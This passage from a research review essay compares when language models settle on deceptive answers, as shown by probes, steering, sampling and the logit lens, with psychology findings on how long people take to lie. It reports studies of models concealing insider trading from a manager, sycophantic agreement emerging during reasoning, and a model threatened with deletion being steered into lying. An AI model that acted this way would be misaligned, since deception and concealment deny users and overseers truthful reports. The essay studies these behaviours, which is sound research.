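A model that is less likely to write one exact sentence could still deceive with different wording. Merrill and Srivastava tested behaviour directly only in Qwen-7B. They took ten points per setting from which the model usually went on to deceive, and steered the selected heads towards honesty for the next 50 tokens. The deception rate fell in every setting, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. The effect may be small partly because the model could commit to deception again after the steering stopped.

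### When sampling makes the choice

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) warns against treating a later report of a choice, such as a commitment sentence, as evidence that the choice existed earlier. He calls this mistake deferred commitment.

His example is a guessing game in which the user tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Suppose the user then guesses 7, the model says no, and at the end the model says its number was 7. The model may not yet have chosen a number when it said no, in which case it wasn't lying, even though the exchange looks like a lie.

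The tokens so far fully determine a model's state. Every run of the game has the same tokens up to "DONE", so every run is in the same state at that point. If the models later name different options, the difference can't come from a choice they made before "DONE". Shkolnikov tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B with a list of ten options, and the models' later answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When he let sampling pick an option and left it in the text, the models' later preference matched it about 99% of the time.

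The argument rules out only a choice that differs between runs. A model's state could still make 7 much more likely than other answers in every run, but then the answers would not be spread out.

Sampling can also produce a false answer that the model ranks below the true one. Shkolnikov showed the models a log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. The models usually favoured "Yes", but sampling sometimes picked "No". The sampling settings left the false answer possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one response in five was false.

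The same logic applies to commitment sentences. If 20% of the continuations after sentence 20 are deceptive, random draws during the rest of the chain determine whether the model deceives. Once the commitment is written in sentence 21, later tokens tend to follow it. A probe at sentence 20 could at best estimate the 20% probability, so it is a mistake in such cases to look for a layer where the model had already decided to lie.

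In another experiment, Shkolnikov avoided the effect of sampling by measuring the probabilities of the answers directly. A model playing a stock trader had acted on a secret tip about a merger, and its manager asked whether it had received non-public information. When the manager didn't know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen than when the manager knew. That is evidence that concealment depended partly on what the listener knew, as strategic deception requires. The effect varied greatly with the wording of the question, from 8 to 59 points in Gemma and from 1 to 25 in Qwen.

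### Whether the outcome is fixed before the reasoning starts

Random draws matter less when the prompt strongly favours one outcome. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a test for this, in which a probe reads each layer at the last token before the reasoning begins and predicts whether the final answer will be yes or no. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) summarises research in which probes at this position reached an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, and steering changed the answer in more than half of cases.

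*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a model's decision to call an external tool. A probe could sometimes predict the decision before the first reasoning token. Steering changed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When it did, the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

These results are consistent with the late commitments in Bluff and the other settings. A model that already has an answer will usually reach it whatever it writes, so the answer is easy to predict, but Merrill and Srivastava deliberately chose situations that could go either way. Deception may also be harder to predict when the model isn't told to deceive. Luikham's probe at the end of the prompt barely beat chance on this kind of deception, though that model wasn't writing a chain of thought.

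For sycophancy, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, followed the preference through both the layers and the reasoning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B questions with an opinion from the user or from "a Stanford professor", and divided each chain of thought into ten equal parts. At each cut, they added the opening of the final answer so that the model had to choose at once. They then used a tuned lens to measure, at every layer,

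$$\Delta L = \text{logit}(\text{answer without the opinion}) - \text{logit}(\text{answer the opinion favours})$$

Before the reasoning began, the last layer already favored the user's opinion on average. When Qwen's prompt contained no opinion, neither answer had a clear lead in the early and middle layers, and the model's own answer pulled ahead only in later layers. As the reasoning continued, the preference for the user's opinion grew in some groups of questions and reversed in others. Some chains of reasoning started out favoring the model's own answer and ended with the user's. Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy develops during the reasoning and isn't fixed at the start.

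Their counts support a more moderate version of this. The table shows how often the model agreed with a user's opinion on factual questions after reasoning, grouped by how it answered when it had to answer directly.

| Model | Agreed directly: still agreed after reasoning | Resisted directly: agreed after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91 of 423 (22%) | 26 of 1,188 (2%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81 of 228 (36%) | 89 of 1,276 (7%) |
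| Llama-3.1-8B | 187 of 352 (53%) | 69 of 762 (9%) |

The initial lean clearly predicts the outcome but doesn't determine it. The counts seem to exclude switches to a third answer, which were common in Llama. When given a user's opinion, Llama chose a third answer in 31% of cases after reasoning and in 4% without it, so less agreement with the user doesn't always mean more truthful answers. Reasoning also didn't reduce agreement in every model. On questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had originally answered correctly, reasoning raised its agreement with users from 8% to 17%.

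The tuned-lens curves add less information than they seem to. Feng and colleagues sorted the questions by the model's answers with and without reasoning, so the questions where the model agreed without reasoning and resisted with it were bound to show a reversal. The curves do add information about how the model moves from one answer to the other, but averaging can make the change look gradual even if each chain of reasoning switched suddenly at a different point.

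The models also always chose the most probable token, so the same prompt would always have produced the same reasoning and answer, even when the model first leaned toward a different answer. Chance played no part in these reversals, unlike in the resampling experiments.

### When the answer departs from the reasoning

A decision in the written reasoning isn't always final. Feng and colleagues found that when models agreed with the user on factual questions after reasoning, the most common flaw was inconsistency, in which the reasoning supported another answer, or none, and the conclusion abruptly switched to the user's. In these cases, the layers that produce the conclusion may matter more than the sentences before it.

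More extreme examples come from QwQ-32B, the reasoning model that Wang and colleagues threatened with deletion. They computed a direction at each of its 64 layers from the difference between threatening and neutral prompts. These directions detected deception poorly in the early layers and most consistently in layers 39 to 50 (61% to 78% depth). They then steered the model by adding the directions at layers 39 to 55, using a prompt that let it choose between lying and honesty. The model never lied under this prompt without steering, but lied 40% of the time with it. In one case, it reasoned that it had to confirm that Malawi is a country, then answered "No". Since the steering continued through the reasoning, it may have pushed the answer towards a lie even after the written reasoning had reached the truth.

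The detection result is weak evidence about when the model decides to lie. Wang and colleagues took the activations at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, and their test compared threatening prompts with prompts that offered a choice. A classifier could do well on this test by detecting only the threat.

The same position may partly explain why Wang and colleagues didn't find the late reversal seen in instructed lies. Threatening and neutral prompts separated first, then true and false statements moved further apart until about layers 51 to 52 (80% to 81% of the model's depth). After that, the difference between true and false statements shrank under the threat but didn't reverse. The researchers suggest that the shrinking reflects an internal conflict. A simpler possibility is that the model was about to start its reasoning rather than give a verdict, so the last layers didn't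 have to represent "yes" or "no". But that doesn't explain why true and false statements stayed apart under the neutral prompt.

Recent models can also do more reasoning without writing it down, so some decisions are again made in the layers rather than in the written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) links this ability to better pretraining and some changes in architecture.

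## How long people take to lie, and whether haste makes them honest

Dombrowski and Corlouer looked for lies that settle late in a language model's layers because psychologists had found that people take longer to lie than to tell the truth. That finding is well supported, but it doesn't show that people's first impulse is to be honest. Someone could need an extra tenth of a second to say something false and still be inclined to cheat from the start. To measure how long a lie takes, researchers tell people when to lie and time their answers. To find out whether the first impulse is to lie, they give people a reason to cheat, hurry some of them, and compare how many cheat in each group.

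### The Sheffield lie test

In the Sheffield lie test, which Spence and colleagues introduced in 2001, participants answer yes-or-no questions on a screen, lying or telling the truth depending on the color of the text. For example, a participant who drank coffee today might see "Did you drink coffee today?" in blue, which means she should lie, so she has to press "no". Later she sees the same question in yellow, which means she should tell the truth, and has to press "yes". The computer times every key press, and the researcher averages the times over many questions. If she takes 1,150 milliseconds on average to lie and 970 to tell the truth, lying takes her 180 milliseconds longer. Because she answers the same questions both ways, the difference can't come from some questions being harder to read or remember.

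*Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 studies, with 3,307 participants in total, that used this test or one of three others. All four tests compare lies and truths from the same person.

| Test | What participants do | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sheffield lie test | Answer the same questions truthfully or falsely, depending on a cue | 180 ms |
| Autobiographical implicit association test | Sort statements with two keys, in one block using the "false" key for something that really happened to them | 149 ms |
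| Differentiation of deception | Lie about one set of items and tell the truth about another | 106 ms |
| Concealed information test | Deny recognising a detail they know, mixed in with details that mean nothing to them | 49 ms |

The average gap across all four was 115 milliseconds. To compare studies with different tasks, Suchotzki and colleagues converted each gap to a standardised effect:

$$d = \frac{\bar{t}_{\text{lie}} - \bar{t}_{\text{truth}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{lie}}^2 + s_{\text{truth}}^2 - 2\,r\,s_{\text{lie}}\,s_{\text{truth}}}}$$

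The numerator is the average gap, and the denominator measures how much the gap varies from person to person. The two $s$ terms are the standard deviations of people's response times when lying and when telling the truth, and $r$ is the correlation between those times. The average $d$ was 1.26, or 1.05 after a correction for publication bias. If individual gaps follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 1.05 means that about 85% of people are slower on average when they lie.

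That doesn't make a slow answer good evidence of a lie. Suppose people's average times have a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds in both conditions and a correlation of 0.88, the value that Suchotzki and colleagues assumed for most tests when a study didn't report one. The formula's denominator is then 98 milliseconds, and a gap of 115 gives a $d$ of 1.17. But 115 milliseconds is little more than half the standard deviation between people, so a stranger who answers slowly could easily be someone who is always slow.

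### How well the gap holds up

Small studies with large effects were overrepresented, which can happen when small studies that find nothing stay unpublished. Suchotzki and colleagues corrected for this with a method called trim and fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the results spread evenly around the average. It added 23 studies and lowered $d$ from 1.26 to 1.05. They also looked at studies that recorded response times only as a secondary measure, such as brain-imaging experiments, where a null result on speed should matter less for publication. The average $d$ in those studies was 1.06, so selective publishing doesn't seem to explain the gap.

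They had left out one study that found an enormous effect in the opposite direction, with lies faster than truths. Its participants had to answer "yes" to tell the truth and "no" to lie, and "yes" was correct on only one trial in ten. Participants may have been slow to tell the truth because they rarely pressed the "yes" key. None of the other 114 studies found lies to be significantly faster than truths.

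The size of the gap varied a great deal, and about 84% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The gap was smaller when researchers urged participants to lie convincingly or beat the test, and in studies that used the implicit association test. Motivated participants may have concentrated harder and lied faster, or they may have slowed their truthful answers on purpose, and the pooled averages don't show which. Deliberate manipulation is possible. In 17 further studies where participants learned how the test worked or how to beat it, the average $d$ was 0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

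Two older meta-analyses of interviews found almost no delay, with a $d$ of 0.02 in one and 0.13 in the other. Suchotzki and colleagues put this down to measurement, since interviewers often used stopwatches, asked few questions and didn't press people to answer quickly. But people also normally lie when they face few questions and no pressure to answer quickly. The gap of about a tenth of a second comes from short, speeded answers at a keyboard, and it may disappear when people can pause before they speak.

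### Where the extra time may go

Walczyk and colleagues' activation-decision-construction-action theory divides a lie into four stages. The question brings the truth to mind, and the person then decides whether and how to alter it, constructs a false answer, and delivers it. Each stage can add time. The theory predicts that a well-rehearsed lie will be easier to tell and that a deeply ingrained truth will make lying harder.

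In the Sheffield lie test, participants do little deciding, because a colour signals whether to lie, and little inventing, because the only possible lie is to press the other key. The test still produced the largest difference in response time between lying and telling the truth of the four tests, which suggests that much of the extra time comes from the truthful answer interfering with the lie.

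Debey, De Houwer and Verschuere tested in 2014 whether people think of the truth before they lie, by showing either the true or the false answer as a distractor next to each question. People lied faster when the distractor was the true answer, even though the false answer was the one they had to give. They seem to have worked out the truth first and then reversed it, so that seeing the true answer saved them a step.

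Arm movements give similar evidence. Duran, Dale and McNamara (2010) had participants answer by pointing a Nintendo Wii controller at one of two options on a screen. When participants lied, their arms veered more towards the true answer before turning to the false one, and this detour accounted for the longer response times.

Both results show that the true answer is active while a person prepares the false one. They don't show that the person has to suppress it, because two active answers can slow a response just by competing. If suppression builds up gradually, the difference in response time between lies and truths should stop growing among a person's slowest responses. Suchotzki and colleagues describe the research on this as inconclusive.

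Switching between honesty and lying also takes time, although it doesn't explain the whole delay. Debey, Verschuere and Crombez found in 2012 that lying slowed answers more when the questions came at a slower pace, perhaps because participants' attention drifted and they briefly lost track of the instruction to lie. Lying may also take longer because it is more arousing than telling the truth, since emotional words slow responses even in tasks that have nothing to do with deceit.

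### Choosing to lie and choosing a lie

Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013), in *Telling Lies*, tried to separate the time it takes to decide to lie from the time it takes to construct the lie. In five experiments, students saw a coloured square and named its colour aloud, either truthfully or falsely. The table gives the average time in milliseconds from when the square appeared to when the student began to answer.

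| Experiment | Condition | Truth | Lie | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told whether to lie | 759 | 823 | 64 |
| 1 | Chose whether to lie | 854 | 857 | 3 |
| 2 | Told whether to lie | 669 | 763 | 94 |
| 2 | Chose whether to lie | 708 | 770 | 62 |
| 3 | One possible lie | 813 | 866 | 53 |
| 3 | Two possible lies | 808 | 937 | 129 |
| 4 | Two possible lies | 729 | 875 | 146 |
| 4 | Three possible lies | 726 | 888 | 162 |
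| 5 | Two permitted lies | 763 | 910 | 147 |
| 5 | One permitted lie | 775 | 860 | 86 |

In the first experiment, the gap disappeared when students chose for themselves. They had pressed a key to record their choice but saw no reminder of it, so some may have been struggling to remember it. The second experiment added a reminder, and the gap returned, though it was smaller than when students followed instructions.

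The gap shrank because truthful answers became slower. In the second experiment, choosing added 39 milliseconds to truthful answers and only 7 to lies, and the 7 could be chance. Williams and colleagues suggest that a person who chooses has to consider both answers and reject one. Someone instructed to lie already has two answers to deal with, so choosing adds little, while someone instructed to tell the truth normally has only one. The extra time may therefore come from departing from whatever is normal in the situation, so telling the truth might be slower than lying in poker.

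These experiments measure the decision's after-effect on the answer, not how long the decision takes, because students made it before the square appeared and the clock started. In an earlier experiment that Williams and colleagues describe, the measured time did include the decision. Participants had to lie whenever a question touched on something embarrassing that they would normally hide from a stranger, and they took longer over these lies than over instructed ones. But they first had to judge whether the question was embarrassing, and that judgment could account for the delay.

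The other three experiments varied the number of available lies. With two colours in use, a student looking at a red square had only one false answer. A third colour added a second false answer and made lies 71 milliseconds slower, while truthful answers took about as long as before. A fourth colour slowed lies by another 13 milliseconds, a difference well within chance. Students therefore seem to take longer because they have to choose between lies, not because they check each one in turn, at least when there are only two or three.

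The fifth experiment always used three colours, but students could not use one of them as a lie. They answered faster when this left one permitted lie than when it left two. Williams and colleagues conclude that people can rule out an unusable lie before they start comparing options.

Having to choose a lie thus accounts for much of the delay, about 59% of the gap with two possible lies in the third experiment and 42% in the fifth. This parallels the objection that lies settle late in a language model because there are more of them to choose from. But when people followed instructions and had only one possible lie, they still took 53 to 94 milliseconds longer to lie than to tell the truth.

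### Practice and mental load

If lying is slow because it is unusual, frequent lying should make it faster. Several experiments with the Sheffield lie test support this. Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and their colleagues found that the gap in response time between lies and truthful answers was larger when most trials called for the truth and shrank when participants lied more often. Williams and colleagues suggest that someone who keeps giving the same false answer may come close to forgetting the true one, because the question becomes so strongly associated with the lie.

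In Suchotzki and colleagues' meta-analysis, the delay for lies was larger in studies with equal numbers of lies and truths than in studies with mostly truths (effect sizes of 1.44 and 1.18), which seems to contradict the idea that lying more often reduces the delay. But the studies with mostly truths were also more likely to urge participants to lie convincingly, which is associated with a smaller delay, so experiments that change only the proportion of lies are better evidence. Preparation also seems to reduce the delay. A review from 1981 found a delay only for unrehearsed lies, and a later meta-analysis of 158 possible signs of deception found a significant delay only when liars had no chance to prepare. Results on practice during the test are mixed.

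Lying might also get harder when people have something else to think about. Vrij and colleagues proposed in 2006 that interviewers could expose liars by giving them a second task that uses up the mental capacity they need for the lie. Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues (2018), in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, tested the idea on 21 studies with 792 participants. The studies taxed people by, for example, having them remember a string of letters, answer in a foreign language or go without sleep.

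| Condition | Truth | Lie | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added load | 1,019 ms | 1,205 ms | 186 ms |
| Added load | 1,054 ms | 1,201 ms | 147 ms |

Giving people an extra mental task slightly narrowed the gap between how long they took to lie and how long they took to tell the truth. Lies took as long as before, but true answers took longer, perhaps because the task interfered with retrieving them. The gap shrank significantly in eight studies, grew significantly in two and showed no clear change in eleven.

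Some of these studies are doubtful tests of the idea. Williams and colleagues' third experiment, which varied the number of available lies, was one of the two in which the gap grew, and their fifth was one of the eight in which it shrank, but neither gave participants anything else to think about. The reduction came mostly from unpublished studies, and the average effect in the published ones was close to zero. The safest reading is that mental load doesn't reliably slow lies more than truths. That counts against the simple view that lying draws on a limited pool of effort and telling the truth draws on almost none.

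### Cheating against the clock

In these experiments, the researchers told people to lie, or at least required a certain number of lies, so the results don't show whether people are inclined to lie. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, let participants cheat for money instead. Each participant rolled a die under a cup, looked at it through a small hole in the top and reported the number. Higher numbers paid more, and nobody else could see the die. The researchers could not identify individual liars, but rolls of a fair die average 3.5, so a group whose reports average much more than that must include some.

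| Experiment | Procedure | Time limit | Average report, limited time | Average report, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roll three times, report the first roll | 20 seconds | 4.56 | 3.87 |
| 2 | Roll once, report that roll | 8 seconds | 4.38 | 3.42 |

In both experiments, people in a hurry reported higher numbers. People with unlimited time and only one roll showed no sign of cheating. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people cheat automatically and need time to stop themselves, and that even with time they cheat if they can find an excuse. Additional rolls provide an excuse, because a participant who has just seen a 6 on the second roll can feel that reporting it is hardly a lie. The researchers also checked whether haste made people misremember their rolls. In one group of 13 students paid for accuracy, 12 remembered their first roll within 20 seconds. In another group of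 13, also paid for accuracy, all remembered their only roll within eight seconds.

Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013), in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)*, challenged the conclusion that honesty requires time. They had people repeatedly report rolls of an eight-sided die, before or after a break, and found that in some settings the immediate response was honest. Shalvi and colleagues replied, in a paper also titled *Honesty requires time*, that the experiments differed in so many ways that they were hard to compare. They added that Foerster and colleagues had observed lying only at the start of the experiment, and took this as support for their own view.

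Larger replications cast more doubt on the original finding. Shalvi and colleagues analyzed only 72 participants in each experiment, and the differences were barely statistically significant. In *Does Honesty Require Time?*, Van der Cruyssen, D'hondt and colleagues (2020) repeated the one-roll experiment with 428 people, following a preregistered plan. The correlation between time pressure and the numbers people reported was close to zero (0.05). The data were 16 times more likely if time pressure had no effect than if it had one.

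Unlike Shalvi and colleagues, however, they had tested participants in large groups, which might affect how private the roll feels. They therefore repeated the experiment with 297 people in small groups. The correlation was 0.03, and the data favoured no effect by nearly ten to one. Two failed replications, with several times as many participants as the original study, are good reason to doubt that time pressure generally makes people cheat in this task.

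### Whether it matters who loses

Other experiments gave conflicting results. In some, people under time pressure sent fewer deceptive messages to a partner, and in others, tired people cheated more. Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, suggested that the effect depends on who is harmed. Lying about a die roll takes money only from the research budget, but when the lie harms an identifiable partner, the impulse to be kind to that person might cancel the impulse to cheat.

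A meta-analysis combined 73 studies, with 12,711 participants, that used methods such as deadlines, distraction or exhaustion to encourage one group to rely on intuition. Relying on intuition raised the odds of lying by 46% when the victim was abstract, but made no difference when the victim was a specific person. With an abstract victim, if 30% of people lied when they had time to think, about 39% would lie when relying on intuition. A second analysis, of 50 studies, found the same pattern in how much people lied.

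The contrast between the two kinds of victim is uncertain. Finding a significant effect for one kind and not the other doesn't show that the two differ, and the direct tests of the difference were borderline (p = 0.052 for the number of liars and p = 0.047 for the size of their lies). Only 16 of the 73 studies of the number of liars had a concrete victim, and only 5 of the 50 studies of the size of lies did. The difference was much clearer among the seven most precise studies, where intuition made people more likely to cheat an abstract victim and less likely to cheat a concrete one. But all four of those with a concrete victim came from two papers by Capraro and his colleagues, so something else about their experiments could explain the difference.

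Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, tested the explanation directly in a preregistered experiment with 764 people in China. Participants rolled three virtual dice on their phones and were paid more for reporting a higher first roll. Some believed they were splitting a fixed sum with another player, who would lose every extra yuan they claimed. Half the participants had 13 seconds in total and half had no time limit. The program never gave a 6 on the first roll, so everyone could gain by overreporting, and it recorded the real rolls, so the researchers could see who lied.

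| Time | Abstract victim | Another player |
|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | 23.0% cheated | 30.9% cheated |
| No limit | 20.4% cheated | 29.3% cheated |

Time pressure had no significant effect with either kind of victim. People cheated more when another player would lose by it, whereas concern for a concrete victim would have made them cheat less. Cheng and colleagues suggest that sharing a pot may have turned the task into a contest. The victim may also have seemed unreal, since the other player was fictitious and participants never met them.

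The result weakens Köbis and colleagues' explanation without ruling it out. Their averages imply that a concrete victim should multiply the effect of haste on the odds of cheating by about 0.66. Cheng and colleagues estimated 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 1.78, which includes 0.66. The deadline was also mild, since people with a time limit took 10.4 seconds on average and people without one took 14.1.

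### Weak evidence and different people

Much of the research on cheating has statistical problems. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, collected 286 statistical results from 99 articles, of which 193 were significant. He estimated that only about 8% of all tests run, including unpublished ones, would have come out significant, and that exact replications of the published significant findings would succeed 38% of the time. He based these estimates on how the significant results clustered just past the threshold. In 11 of the 61 articles with more than one result, the results were too uniform to be plausible. Separately, the field has also been affected by retractions and allegations of fraud.

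Köbis and colleagues' meta-analysis has some of this weakness too. It includes many unpublished studies, which helps, but in 30 of the 73 studies, researchers tried to exhaust participants' self-control before the test. Cheng and colleagues note that such manipulations now often show effects near zero in large replications. Recent experiments haven't settled the matter either. In 2023 experiments cited by Cheng and colleagues, Reis, Pfister and Foerster found that mental load made people more honest, and Ling, Loh and Kurniawan found that a night without sleep didn't make people cheat more.

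The disagreement may arise partly because people differ in what they have to resist. In *Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios* (2024), 95 students judged pictures of red dots over 288 trials. When honesty and temptation were in clear conflict, 43 students never cheated, and the other 52 cheated about 30 times each on average. Haste might make habitual cheaters cheat more and leave habitually honest people unaffected, or it might push the two groups in opposite directions. An average over both groups could then show no effect.

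Cheng and colleagues looked for such differences in their own data. People who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, cheated more, as did people who were more sensitive to rewards, but neither trait changed the effect of time pressure. Moral identity, the importance people attach to being a good person, did seem to change it. Surprisingly, people with a strong moral identity cheated more when they had to hurry. But this was one of ten interactions tested in an exploratory analysis, and it only just reached significance (p = 0.046). If the ten tests were independent and there were no real interactions, the chance of at least one significant result would be 40%.

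### Why a fast lie need not be a first impulse

Even if spontaneous lies are faster than spontaneous truths, that doesn't establish that lying was the first impulse. Tabatabaeian, Dale and Duran made a similar comparison in 2015 and reported that self-serving dishonest choices can run more smoothly than honest ones. Duran and colleagues saw the reverse in the arm movements of people instructed to lie.

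In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for many kinds of quick choice, a person's preference starts between two thresholds and drifts until it reaches one. The response time depends on both the starting point and the speed of the drift, so a quick lie doesn't imply that the person was first inclined to lie. In an invented example that leaves out the model's random fluctuations, the threshold for honesty is +10 and the threshold for lying is −10. Anna starts at 0 and drifts towards lying at 20 units per second, so she lies after 0.5 seconds. Ben starts at +4, leaning towards honesty, but a larger reward pulls him towards lying at 35 units per second. He has 14 units to cover and lies after 0.4 seconds, sooner than Anna despite his initial leaning.

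A strict deadline could reveal the difference. If Ben and Anna have to answer immediately, they might settle for a threshold of 3 in either direction. Ben, already past +3, would tell the truth, while Anna would soon reach −3 and lie. Deadlines are therefore better than response times for studying first impulses, but only if they are tight enough. In Shalvi and colleagues' one-roll experiment, people under pressure still took 4.6 seconds on average to roll, look and report, so an honest inclination that lasted half a second would have passed long before they answered.

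Both sides of the dispute could be right. The truth may be the first answer to come to mind, as the experiments with instructed lies suggest, and cheating may still be the first plan a person forms about what to say. Suchotzki and colleagues use Walczyk's stages to make a similar point. The experiments on cheating concern the decision to lie, while most experiments on response time concern what happens after that decision. A reward could make the decision easy even if the false answer still takes longer to produce than the true one.

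### Slow lies and strategic lies

In the experiments that found a delay, the lies usually deceived nobody. A student who calls a red square blue is following an instruction from someone who can see the square. With two colours, an instruction to name the other colour would set the same task without mentioning lying. Williams and colleagues say they were less interested in the intention to create a false belief than in the mental work of saying something untrue. Their results, and most of those from the Sheffield lie test, are about instructed lies.

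Cheating for money is closer to strategic deception, because a false report pays only if the researcher accepts it. But in the usual version of the task, researchers can't tell which reports were false, so they can't measure how long the false ones took. Cheng and colleagues could tell, but they compared the times of people with and without a deadline, not those of cheats and honest players. It is not well established whether a strategic lie takes longer than an instructed one, or by how much.

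The factors known to affect the delay don't depend on whether the liar has a strategy. Lies take longer when there are several to choose from, and less time when the liar has lied often or prepared the answer. A fraudster with a strategy may answer at once because he has rehearsed his story, while a student without one may hesitate because she has to invent a false hair colour on the spot. Whether lies take longer than truths also depends on the situation. In Williams and colleagues' first experiment, students took 854 milliseconds to tell a truth they had chosen to tell, and 823 to tell a lie on instruction.

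## Whether layers in a model can be compared with time in a person

A person who finds a lie difficult can take an extra tenth of a second to tell it, but a standard language model can't, because it runs every layer once for each token. A 32-layer model runs 32 layers whether it names Canberra or Sydney as Australia's capital. If the honest and lying prompts are equally long, the two answers take the same number of operations. A lie takes more computation only if it contains more tokens, and a true answer of the same length would take just as much.

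This rules out a literal comparison of response times for one-token answers. But an answer may settle earlier or later among the fixed number of layers, as instructed lies seem to. If the preference is final by layer 15 of 32, a program that read out the answer there and stopped would get the same result with about half the computation. Engineers use this in "early exit" methods, which skip the remaining layers once a prediction looks stable. The settling layer might therefore indicate how much of the computation an answer needed, even though the model always runs every layer. Researchers have tested whether such measures track how difficult people find a task, but on tasks that involve no lying.

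### Tempting wrong answers

Jennifer Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, compared people with 20 models. Eighteen were language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two were image-recognition models. In five of the six tasks, some items had a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. Asked for the capital of Illinois, for example, people may think of Chicago before Springfield.

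| Task | Tempting wrong answer | No tempting wrong answer | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a capital | 42 items (Chicago for Illinois) | 20 items (Marseilles for France) | 56 people typing |
| Choose between two cities | The same 42 | The same 20 | 41 people pressing keys |
| Classify an animal | 6 items (whale as fish) | 13 items (salmon as mammal) | 108 people moving a mouse |
| Infer a worker's gender | 40 items (a carpenter who is a grandmother) | 40 items (a carpenter who is a grandfather) | None |
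| Judge whether an argument is valid | 48 items (logic conflicts with belief) | 144 items | Answers and response times |
| Recognise distorted objects | Not divided | Not divided | Answers and response times |

Hu and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer to get $\Delta_\ell$, the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one. Their first measure, change of mind, uses the lowest value that $\Delta_\ell$ reaches, $m$, and its value at the last layer, $\Delta_L$:

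$$\text{CoM} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m \geq 0 \\ \min(0, \Delta_L) - m & \text{if } m < 0 \end{cases}$$

Their second measure, time to decision, is the earliest layer from which the correct answer stays ahead, or the last layer if it never does. (The printed formula takes the latest such layer, which would always be the last one, but the description makes clear that they mean the earliest.) When the model ends on the correct answer, time to decision is the same as the settling layer for a choice between two candidates.

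Suppose that in a 32-layer model, Springfield is furthest behind Chicago at layer 16, where it trails by 2.0, then takes the lead for good at layer 26 and finishes 3.0 ahead. Change of mind is 0 − (−2.0) = 2.0, and time to decision is 26, or 81% of the model's depth. If Chicago were still ahead by 0.5 at the end, change of mind would be −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5 and time to decision would be 32. Springfield never takes the lead in this second case, so a high change-of-mind score doesn't always mean that the preference switched.

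Both measures were generally higher for items with a tempting wrong answer, but change-of-mind scores were not higher in the tasks on gender and valid arguments. In the recall task, OLMo-2 13B favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and the capital in later ones. Throughout their layers, GPT-2, the smallest model, favoured the tempting city and Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, the capital. Across tasks, mid-sized models had the highest change-of-mind scores and the largest models decided earliest.

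One explanation is that small models often lack the right answer and large ones retrieve it quickly, so answers compete mainly in mid-sized models. But mid-sized models also tended to score highest on items without a tempting answer, so competition can't be the whole explanation. The lens may also contribute, because early layers favour common words and people write about Chicago more than about Springfield. Hu and colleagues found similar results with the tuned lens in the models that had one.

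In these honest runs, the false answer came first and the truth replaced it, the reverse of the override that researchers look for in lies. A model answering honestly about Australia's capital might likewise favour Sydney at first and then Canberra. If so, a lie that kept Sydney could settle earlier than the truth. A study might therefore conclude that lying is easier than telling the truth if it used mostly questions of this kind, but harder if it used questions like "What is the capital of France?"

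### What the layers predicted about people

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the changes across layers could predict human difficulty better than the model's output alone. They started with a regression that used four properties of the final layer: its entropy, the rank and probability of the correct answer, and that answer's lead over the wrong one. They added one measure of these changes at a time and checked whether the prediction improved. Besides change of mind and time to decision, the measures included totals across all layers and the layer at which a quantity changed most.

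The human measures were accuracy, response time and several signs of hesitation. In the typing task, the signs included how long people waited before starting their final answer and how often they pressed backspace. In the animal task, they included how far the mouse strayed from a straight path to the chosen answer and how often it changed direction.

Adding layer dynamics improved predictions of both accuracy and the measures of difficulty in many combinations of model and task. It also improved on a baseline taken from the middle layer. In other combinations, the dynamics explained almost nothing. In the text tasks, human accuracy was on average more closely related to measures of the model's confidence in the correct answer, while human hesitation was more closely related to measures of the model's uncertainty. Larger models matched people better on some tasks but worse on the animal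 task.

These results are limited even as evidence about honest answers. For the capital cities, Hu and colleagues collected human data only for the 42 items with a tempting answer, so they could predict which of those items people found hardest but couldn't show that people were slower on those 42 than on the other 20. The results also don't match particular layers to particular moments in human thought.

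The experiments suggest that questions that are hard for people also tend to take a slower or less direct course through a model's layers. If lying makes a question harder, a lie could settle late for the same reason, but these experiments provide no evidence that lying has this effect, because nobody asked the people or the models to lie.

### Reading times

Other studies compare layers with how people read, using surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. People generally take longer to read words with high surprisal. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) calculated surprisal from every layer of 21 models and tested which layers best predicted different human measures.

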